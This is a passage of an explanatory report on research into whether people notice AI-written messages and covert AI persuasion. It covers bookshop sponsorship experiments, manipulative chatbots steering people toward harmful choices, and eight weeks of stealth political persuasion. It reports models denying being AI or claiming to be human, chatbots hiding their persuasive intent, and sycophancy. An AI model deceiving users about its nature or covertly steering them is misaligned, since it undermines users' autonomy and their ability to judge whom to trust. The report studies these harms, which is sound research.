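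Zhu and Molnar think even the third group was too trusting, because 46 per cent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But that figure is a share of people, not of messages. On average the participants had done it on about two days out of fourteen, and sometimes only for editing, so a 19 per cent chance that a chatbot wrote a whole email may have been about right. The result for the group that learned nothing is more troubling. People seem able to make a reasonable guess once somebody raises the possibility of AI, but they don't think of it on their own.

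More familiarity with AI has not obviously made people more suspicious of the messages they receive. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that the same researchers ran seven months later, with 654 people and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. The result was the same, and people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect that others did. Molnar contrasts this with universities, where instructors constantly look for AI and sometimes see it in work that students wrote themselves. Suspicion may depend more on the setting than on how well people know the technology. But both experiments used imagined situations, and people might be warier if money or a real date were at stake.

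### Asking the machine

Someone who suspects they are talking to an AI can ask. *RealityTest*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, examines what people ask and how AI systems reply. In a survey of 503 British adults, 63 per cent remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

The team then gave 784 people from 49 countries the last turn of an imaginary conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31 per cent of the replies. Others asked personal questions ("Are you married?") or requested something a program couldn't easily do ("Can we video call?"). More than a third of the replies contained no attempt to find out, partly because some people had misunderstood the task. People asked directly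 less often in dating scenarios, presumably because the question would insult a human match.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text-based AI models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models had no instructions about whether to admit being an AI. They plainly admitted it between 8 and 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13 per cent of its replies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so in 86 per cent. The researchers also counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, so a low figure doesn't mean that a model usually claimed to be human. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, so two customers who asked the same chatbot the same thing in different words could easily get different answers.

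The company that deploys a model can also tell it not to disclose that it is an AI. According to the web summary of AISI's *RealityTest*, adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions cut disclosure to between 3 and 27 per cent. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading models and found that all of them hid being an AI when told to, and that seven claimed to be human without any such instruction if the task rewarded it. A denial is therefore very weak evidence that a customer is talking to a human, though a clear admission of being an AI is still informative.

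A strong motive to detect an AI may not protect people either. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports on games in which 16,000 people had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. AI systems were still better than humans at getting secret information out of them. Players may have failed to recognise the AI, or they may have suspected it was an AI but been persuaded anyway.

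### Ten points, whatever the label

A reliable label would let people know that a message came from an AI. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether it would also make them harder to persuade, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated their support for a position on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a message arguing for the position and rated it again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about who wrote it. Everyone assigned to the same policy read the same text.

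Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people's support changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or how willing they were to share it.

The AI label raised persuasion by an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from a fall of 1.73 points to a rise of 1.96. The label might therefore have removed up to about a fifth of the message's effect, but probably not more. It may have made the message slightly less persuasive than the human expert label did. The estimated difference was 1.04 points, or 1.82 among people who believed the label, but neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. Older people, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

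Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give the labels a good chance of mattering. They described the AI as an expert, and a plain "AI-generated" label might lower trust more. The data are from 2024, and opinions of AI may have shifted since then.

Some earlier studies had found that people rate AI-written text lower. In one of those reviewed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants judged the same arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But Gallegos and colleagues point to evidence that how persuasive people judge an argument to be doesn't always match how much it influences them. The people who thought badly of Alex were also judging the sender, not the claims in the email. A reader can find it lazy or insincere to use a chatbot and still accept what the chatbot wrote.

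Ignoring the label isn't obviously a mistake, either. Good reasons for paying student athletes are good whether a person or an AI wrote them. Readers would have reason to trust a labeled message less only if AI authorship made it more likely to be false or slanted, and they can't learn that from the label.

### Not worth arguing with

Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even lower people's resistance to persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to a chatbot and others they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's stated opinion.

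People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said this was because it couldn't really hold an opinion or because its position was more or less hard-coded. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and that not defending their own view made them more open to the opposite one.

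An earlier debating experiment provided tentative evidence of this. People who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to agree with it, but the researchers warned, according to FBK Magazine, that people might have decided their opponent was an AI because they already agreed with it. Tomaino avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each person was told.

The emails from Alex suggest that most people assume they are dealing with a human until they learn otherwise. If so, requiring chatbots to identify themselves would move people from the group that argued back more to the group that argued back less, which could undermine the rule's purpose of protecting consumers. But this is a long way to extrapolate from a chat about exercise. Customers may already expect a shop's chat window to contain a bot, and they may argue harder when money is involved.

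*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Tormala, Lu and Duhachek in which everyone read the same arguments against a position they held. The researchers had prepared the arguments themselves but told some people that an AI had generated them. Those people were more open to the arguments, more willing to share them and look for more, and less hostile to the other side. Being more open isn't the same as changing their minds, and Tormala points out that openness could be good or bad, depending on whether the information is accurate.

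More important for manipulation, people were open in this way because they thought of AI as well informed, unbiased and without any intention to persuade. That view would be wrong in the headphone shop, because the shop has told the assistant what to sell. A customer who learned only that the assistant was an AI might assume it was unbiased and relax.

These results are compatible with the experiment on labels, because an AI may seem more trustworthy than a political opponent without seeming more trustworthy than an expert. The labels experiment compared the AI with a human expert, and its participants read a single message and had nobody to argue with. Tomaino compared the AI with an ordinary participant, and Walsh quotes Tormala's explanation that people tend to dismiss a human opponent as uninformed and biased.

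### Whose side is it on?

If people listen to AI partly because it seems neutral, they should resist it more when they think it is politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of the belief and had been told not to make anything up. All of them knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

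Before the conversation, one group read no warning, and another read a general warning that AI systems may still be biased and are not a definitive source of truth. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The fourth read the same message, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the false belief (0–4 scale) |
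|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| Its training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 |

The strongest message cut persuasion by 28 per cent, and the share of people who abandoned the belief entirely fell from 34 to 22 per cent. The general notice had almost no effect compared with no message. Given the margin of error, it is unlikely to have cut persuasion by more than about a sixth.

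People who had read the strongest message wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. Arguing back was associated with resistance here, as it was in the conversations about exercise. But none of these experiments assigned people to argue or not, so arguing may be partly a sign of resistance rather than its cause.

The message about ChatGPT's politics made people better at resisting its persuasion, but ChatGPT's replies were meant to correct them, so most of the information they resisted was good. They hadn't noticed any steering for themselves either, because the researchers had told them which way to expect it. The researchers told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, choosing true facts to support each claim. A politician could use the same method to make voters distrust a chatbot that was giving them accurate information.

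### What a rule about labels can do

Recognizing that an AI wrote a message and noticing that the message is steering the reader are different abilities. People who are good at one may also tend to be good at the other, but we can't infer that from these experiments because none of them tested both in the same people.

A label saying that a message came from an AI spares people from having to detect it themselves, which can be useful even if the label doesn't make anyone harder to persuade. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) refers to reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. An honest label would expose this kind of lie about identity, as it would on a dating site, but people running such schemes won't add one voluntarily. Labels also matter to people who simply want to know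 whether a friend wrote the apology they are reading.

One sentence of instructions is enough to make most models hide that they are AI, so a disclosure rule also has to apply to the companies that deploy them. The rule can't rely on customers asking whether they are talking to an AI, since most people would ask indirectly or not at all.

An AI label, though, doesn't give people the information they need to protect themselves from manipulation. The headphone customer needs to know that the shop has told the assistant to promote the Corvo, and Ines needs to know who owns the fund. Neither would learn this from a notice that "AI can be biased", which resembles the notice that had almost no effect on conversations with ChatGPT. Lawmakers could require companies to disclose whose interests a chatbot serves and what it has been instructed to recommend, as a "Sponsored" label does in a limited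 way. But companies couldn't disclose a slant that a model picked up in training without their knowledge, so people would have to notice that steering themselves.

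## Can people tell when an AI is steering them?

Someone who knows that a shop's assistant is an AI still has to work out whether it is steering them, and towards what. They can ask themselves why they have come to want the Corvo headphones, or check whether the assistant describes the Corvo differently from other headphones. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists doubted that people could reliably explain their own preferences by asking themselves.

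### The pair on the right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one demonstration, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who give reasons for a choice are often offering a plausible theory, much as an onlooker might, rather than reporting what happened in their minds.

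People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) called *the bias blind spot*. One explanation is that people look for bias in themselves through introspection, which rarely reveals it, but judge others by their behavior.

Both findings are mainly about whether people notice that their own views have changed. A customer can notice that an assistant is pushing the Corvo by reading what it writes, without examining their own thinking. People could therefore be good at detecting steering even though they are poor at introspection.

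### Two thousand readers choose a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the experiment closest to the headphone shop, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books suited people no better than the others on average, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

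Each person shopped in one of five ways, chosen at random:

1. A search engine put sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
2. A chatbot put the sponsored book first among its suggestions and described every book neutrally.
3. A chatbot did the same but also tried to persuade the customer to choose the sponsored book.
4. A chatbot tried to persuade the customer, who had read a warning that it would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on them.
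5. A chatbot tried to persuade the customer and had instructions to hide that it was doing so.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, also assigned at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The experiment took place in January and February 2026, and more capable models have come out since.

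| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct share of the books they named, if they reported bias | "Detection accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
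| Persuading chatbot that hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to what people chose. When the chatbot was told to persuade them, about 34 more people out of every 100 chose a sponsored book than with the neutral chatbot. The five models did not differ reliably from one another.

The warning and labels disclosed that the chatbot was promoting particular products, which an "AI-generated" label does not do. Sponsored choices still fell by only 5.7 percentage points, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the disclosure may have removed a good part of the chatbot's effect or none of it.

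Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots described the books. The persuading chatbots praised almost every sponsored book in superlatives, often said that it matched the customer's tastes, and wrote 67 more words about it on average than about the others. They rarely told outright lies. The tactics most closely associated with success, though, were about the rival books, which the chatbots hedged with caveats or described in a flat sentence that gave nobody a reason to read them. (The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that these tactics caused the choices.)

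Customers may find this kind of steering hard to spot. They can notice extravagant praise in a single description, but to notice that a chatbot has undersold a book, they have to compare descriptions or already know something about the book. Similarly, in the simulations of sycophantic chatbots, informed users coped worse with selectively chosen facts than with invented data.

### What "detection accuracy" counts

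Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and asked those who said yes to name the products they thought the system had favoured. They defined detection accuracy as the share of those named products that were sponsored, and gave everyone who reported no bias a score of zero.

The figure for the persuading chatbot was only 17.9 per cent because most customers reported no bias at all. The roughly 22 per cent who did report bias usually knew what the chatbot was pushing, since on average 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 18 per cent.

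The 17.9 per cent also isn't comparable with the 20 per cent that guessing would give, because people who reported no bias didn't guess. If the researchers had made everyone name a book, even customers with no idea would have been right about a fifth of the time.

The figures show that the chatbot swayed some people who reported no bias. It changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 customers, but only 22 reported bias. Even if it swayed all 22, it must also have swayed about 12 others who didn't report any. The true number is probably larger, because some of the people who noticed presumably resisted. The chatbot that hid its persuasion swayed about 14 in every 100 customers, and 15 reported bias. Those totals don't rule out that everyone it swayed reported bias, though that would be a remarkable coincidence.

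In the labelled version, everyone had read that the chatbot would promote some books and had seen the labels, but 60 per cent still reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some customers may also have noticed the promotion but not called it bias, because the shop had been open about it. If so, the question underestimates how many people noticed, at least in that group.

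### After the reveal

At the end of the session, customers could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, told customers which books were sponsored, and let them choose again.

The share of people who kept their book fell from 37.6 to 32.4 per cent in the group with the persuading chatbot, and by about 5 points in the other two persuasion groups. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points with the search engine, though the 1.2-point drop could be chance.

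Salvi and colleagues point out that most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the persuasion, and they think the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. But the drop of 5 points is larger than it sounds, because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 152 people in the persuading chatbot's group who first kept their book, 26 gave it up after the explanation, or about one in six. Five others switched from the dollar to the book. The proportion who gave up their book may be higher among people whose book was sponsored, since the rest learned nothing bad about their choice.

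Even so, the fact that people stand by a choice is weak evidence that nobody manipulated them into it. The stocking shoppers would presumably have stood by theirs. People who have come up with reasons why a book suits them may still believe those reasons after learning why the chatbot recommended it.

The customers also had little at stake. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, but more than 60 per cent of people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. Many evidently didn't care much which book they got, and people who don't care have little reason to resist a suggestion or to wonder why someone is making it. They might be far more watchful when buying a car. But Ines had $20,000 at stake and still trusted her assistant, partly because she found the subject difficult.

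### Points for bad advice

Steering can also lead people to a bad choice, unlike the bookshop's random promotions, which were no worse than the alternatives. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people short scenarios about money or emotional problems. In one, someone on a limited budget wants to buy a fitness tracker and has four options. One meets the person's needs. The others are a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget one with needless features, and a low-priced one with a costly subscription.

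Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot was neutral and tried to help. A second, manipulative version had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option. It earned 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one, and none if they chose the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, urgency and guilt.

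| | Neutral chatbot | Manipulative chatbot | Manipulative chatbot with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: mentioned a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: mentioned a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's summary gives different values for two of these figures, 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot on money and 62.3 per cent for the manipulative one. The difference between the chatbots is large on either set of numbers. "Moved to a harmful option" also includes people who started with a different harmful option rather than the best one.

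Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. For financial decisions, 87 per cent said the manipulative chatbot without tactics was helpful, compared with 98 per cent for the neutral chatbot. The helpfulness ratings alone don't establish Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, because people can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he works on commission.

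The mentions of hidden motives are better evidence. The researchers counted participants who brought up such motives unprompted when describing their overall impressions. Very few did so about the neutral chatbot, so this measure produces hardly any false alarms. But it misses anyone who was suspicious and didn't write it down, so 13 and 29 per cent are minimum estimates of how many people were suspicious. The groups were also small, at about 40 people each. On money, about five people mentioned a motive for one manipulative chatbot and about eleven for the other.

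People were less likely to notice the steering when the subject was emotional, although they also moved to harmful options less often. The harmful options there were ways of coping, such as avoiding a problem or blaming oneself for it. Shoppers know from experience with pushy salesmen what an upsell looks like, but someone whose friend is angry with them may have no similar reason to suspect that a comforting chatbot is steering them.

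Participants gave their preferences about a stranger's imaginary problem, which probably made them less careful than they would be with their own money. The researchers also excluded people with current physical or mental illnesses to protect them, which may have removed some of the people whom manipulation affects most.

### A lonely user and a hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied questions closer to those people ask chatbots every day, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Each of the 1,035 British and American participants chose a topic, rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The investing statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

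Some of the chatbots had a hidden harmful incentive, such as making the user dependent on them or selling something. Others had a hidden prosocial one, such as encouraging the user's independence, and the rest were meant to be balanced. At each turn, the software offered the manipulative chatbots emotional, social and attention-based tactics, and they could use one or none. Some chatbots of each kind also had information about the user's personality, values and background, and instructions to use it.

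In the paper's first version, from March 2026, Shen and colleagues report that harmful incentives shifted beliefs significantly more than prosocial ones, and that personal information made no detectable difference. The current version leaves out this analysis. Across all the conversations, including the balanced ones, the average shift was only 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero. The typical participant's beliefs hardly changed, while some participants' beliefs shifted a lot in either direction.

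These shifts are much smaller than the ones in the bookshop, but a change of belief and a choice between similar books aren't directly comparable. A small push can be enough to make a customer who slightly prefers one book choose the other, but it might barely change a rating on a 100-point scale.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether conversations that look more manipulative change people's beliefs more. They had GPT-4o apply the methods of four earlier studies, which check text for features such as deception and manipulative tactics. Nearly all of these measures were unrelated to how far the person's belief had moved. The exception was a rating of the conversation's overall persuasiveness, which was only weakly related to the shift.

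If this also holds for human readers, someone who has learned to recognise guilt trips and false urgency could spot many manipulation attempts that wouldn't have worked on them anyway, but miss a subtle suggestion that did. Recognising a tactic is still useful, because a tactic that fails on one person may work on another. But testing whether people can label manipulative sentences doesn't measure how well they can protect themselves.

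Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly how much each person's belief would change. Given the conversation and the person's first rating, GPT-4o made predictions that had a correlation of 0.46 with the real shifts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of that correlation may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Still, the result suggests that an outsider can learn something from a transcript about who has been influenced. Ines's sister might learn more about the chat's influence by reading it than Ines would by asking herself why she likes the fund.

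### Steering without a plan

The researchers in these experiments knew what each chatbot was meant to do because they wrote its instructions. But a chatbot can also push people in a direction that nobody chose. Smith and colleagues note that training and system design can introduce such a slant without any malicious instruction, which makes its source especially hard for users to recognise.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early study of slanted writing assistants, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The researchers created the slant deliberately, but a company could release a slanted assistant without knowing it. This influence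 is unusually hard for writers to notice, because they accept each suggestion and the result looks like their own argument.

Sycophancy may be even harder to notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal conflicts with AI systems. People who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the AI more. A pushy assistant keeps steering customers back to something they didn't ask for, whereas a flattering one reinforces what people already think, so they have no disagreement to notice.

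Unintended steering isn't inevitable, though. Shen and colleagues tested two balanced chatbots, and the one that had information about the user produced no shift on average. The other moved people by 3.5 points, but that result was borderline and one of the statistical tests didn't confirm it. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, roughly three in ten participants with a money scenario moved to a harmful option after talking to a neutral chatbot. The researchers suggest that biases in the model may be partly responsible. But the experiment had no comparison group that rated the options twice without talking to a chatbot, so it isn't clear how many participants would have changed their minds anyway.

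It is also hard to measure how well people notice unintended steering. In the bookshop, researchers could check customers' answers against the books the software had marked as sponsored. They have no such list when a chatbot's slant comes from its training. They would first have to establish the slant by comparing the beliefs of people who used that chatbot with those of similar people who used another, and then ask whether individual users had noticed it.

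### Asking when it is over

All three experiments on steering collected people's impressions after the conversation. By then, some people may have forgotten a moment of suspicion, and the question itself can create suspicion. Shen and colleagues asked how manipulative the chatbot had been, and explained that this meant having a hidden incentive and trying to push the person towards it. That explanation would introduce the possibility to anyone who hadn't considered it.

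Salvi and colleagues' question could also have discouraged people from reporting any bias they noticed. Customers who said yes had to answer another question, and nobody paid them for being right. Some may have had a vague suspicion but said no because they couldn't point to a particular book.

People also sometimes report bias when there is little to notice. In the bookshop experiment, about 11 per cent did so with the search engine, and about the same share did with the neutral chatbot. Both put sponsored books first, so these reports weren't strictly false alarms. But the people who reported bias with the search engine identified sponsored books barely more often than chance, so most of them were probably guessing. The experiment had no version without promotion, so it couldn't measure how often people report bias when there is none.

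If customers suspect an honest assistant about 11 per cent of the time, their suspicion isn't very informative. Suppose half of all shop assistants secretly push a product and customers notice as often as they did with the persuading chatbot. About two thirds of the customers who report bias will then be right. If only one assistant in ten pushes a product, fewer than one in five will be right, because there are many more honest assistants to suspect wrongly.

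A customer's lack of suspicion is even weaker evidence that the assistant isn't steering them. If half the assistants steer customers, 47 per cent of the customers who report nothing will still have talked to one that does, only slightly less than the 50 per cent among all customers.

The share of customers who reported bias was only 4 points higher for the chatbot that hid its persuasion than for the neutral chatbot, a difference that could be chance. But those who reported bias with the concealing chatbot named the right books much more often, so a few customers had evidently noticed what it was doing.

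### What it costs to hide

Hiding the persuasion made the chatbot roughly three fifths less effective. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that persuaded openly led to about 34 extra sponsored choices per 100 customers, and the one that hid its intent led to about 14.

Hidden persuasion was no harder to detect than open persuasion, relative to how much it influenced people. Open persuasion raised the detection score by 14 points over the neutral chatbot, and hidden persuasion raised it by 6. Both chatbots gained between two and two and a half extra choices for each extra point of detection. These figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that hidden persuasion was harder to notice mainly because the chatbot did less persuading.

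The text of the conversations supports this. When the chatbots had to hide their intent, their descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 words longer when they didn't. They also appealed to the customer's tastes about half as much and largely stopped giving rival books flat, one-line descriptions. Salvi and colleagues calculate that differences in tactics and writing style account for more than 90 per cent of the gap between the two versions in how often customers chose sponsored books.

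A manipulative chatbot can also become easier to notice without becoming much more effective. When Sabour and colleagues tested chatbots on financial decisions, giving the chatbot a list of psychological tactics more than doubled the share of people who mentioned a hidden motive. The share who moved to a harmful option was about 60 per cent with or without the list, though the tactics did seem to change people's ratings of the options somewhat more.

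A shop that expects to see a customer only once has little reason to hide its attempts to persuade, since open persuasion sold far more sponsored books and most customers reported no bias anyway. A company whose assistant people consult every day has more to lose if they become suspicious, so it may prefer hidden persuasion, which is weaker but can be repeated. In the bookshop, where each person shopped once, hidden persuasion still raised sponsored choices by half.

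Better models might also lose less influence when they hide their persuasion. When chatbots were told to conceal it, the share of customers who chose a sponsored book ranged from 29 per cent with DeepSeek v3.2 to 51 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. Only about 80 people talked to each model, so those differences could be due to chance. If they are real, some models can already hide their intent and keep most of their influence.

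## How much does hidden AI influence change in everyday use?

The effect of hidden influence depends on how persuasive chatbots are and how often they have a chance to persuade. People came to the experimental bookshop to choose a book, so the chatbot never had to bring the subject up. A company that wants its chatbot to change people's politics has a harder task, because many users go weeks without mentioning politics.

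### When the conversation is guaranteed

Current models persuade people better than professionals do when they have the opportunity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations from experiments run with AISI. In most of them, the researchers measured how far a discussion moved British participants' views on a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The discussions took a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

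The researchers tried to give the humans every advantage. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the AI models moved people's views by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9.

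The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind after coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. A debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the unrestricted models produced 294 words almost instantly. The models seem to have won largely by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the restricted version.

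Participants were poor at telling which of those claims were false. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Everyone could see that their partner was arguing for something, so this doesn't show that they failed to notice steering. But they mostly missed the false claims, which are one of the plainer clues that a speaker is misleading you.

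When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also point out that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

### Eight weeks with a helpful assistant

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) start from this episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and test what a company might achieve with subtler influence.

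They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. People who already used an AI system could bring a document from it describing their preferences, so that the new assistant would feel familiar. For four weeks participants got used to it, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

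- **Stealth (1,422 people):** the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instructions.
- **Single conversation (632 people):** the assistant had no such instructions, but in the final survey a different chatbot argued openly against the person's view.

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, it has had some support in both parties, and few voters have a settled opinion. It also comes up naturally when people talk about work, money or automation. AI companies have an obvious interest in it, as a possible response to job losses their products may cause.

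Under its secret instructions, the assistant was to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation and only if there was a natural opening. Participants could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the assistant had plenty of chances to bring it up.

The assistant could bring up basic income in very few conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. This nearly doubled the share, but 40 per cent of the stealth group still never saw the topic mentioned. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

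| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| The same shift as votes on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in "trying to persuade me" ratings | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Rise in "biased" ratings | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |
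| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the one-point change in votes includes zero, running from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7.

### What it did to the people it reached

The 0.034 figure is an average over the whole stealth group, including people who never received an argument from the assistant. People who talk to a chatbot about jobs and taxes may differ from everyone else in other ways, so looking only at those who did receive an argument could mislead. Velez and colleagues instead assumed that the instructions could change people's views only if the assistant argued its side to them. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of that by 51 percentage points. If this half of the group accounts for the whole average, its members moved about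 twice as far, by 0.068 (0.034 ÷ 0.51, calculated from unrounded figures).

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of openings can't be the whole explanation. A couple of sentences in a conversation about something else are also a weak form of persuasion. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views didn't clearly move any further. However, even the first group received fewer than two arguments each on average, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of months of steady repetition.

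The comparison with the open conversation is also a little unfair to stealth. People gave their views right after the open conversation, whereas the assistant's last remark about basic income might have been weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the day before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099, compared with 0.059 for those with an opening in the previous week. (These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the figures are only suggestive.)

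The team had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. In the study with the debaters, AI persuasion kept about 14 per cent of its effect after several months. If the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05. The stealth effect would presumably fade too, but the tenfold difference measured on the day of the survey may not last through the following year.

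Velez and colleagues give other reasons their result could be too high or too low. A company would probably do worse on abortion or immigration, where people hold firmer views, and its users wouldn't be paid to have ten conversations a week. But a determined company could train its model to persuade or feed it slanted sources, instead of just adding a paragraph of instructions. Its users might also have trusted its chatbot for years rather than a month. And the participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive material, a warning that real users of a slanted chatbot wouldn't get.

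### Did they notice?

At the end, participants rated how far they agreed that the assistant had been trying to persuade them. The stealth group's average rating was 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group's, or about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. General suspicion of chatbots can't explain the difference, because the control group answered the same question about an assistant with no hidden goal.

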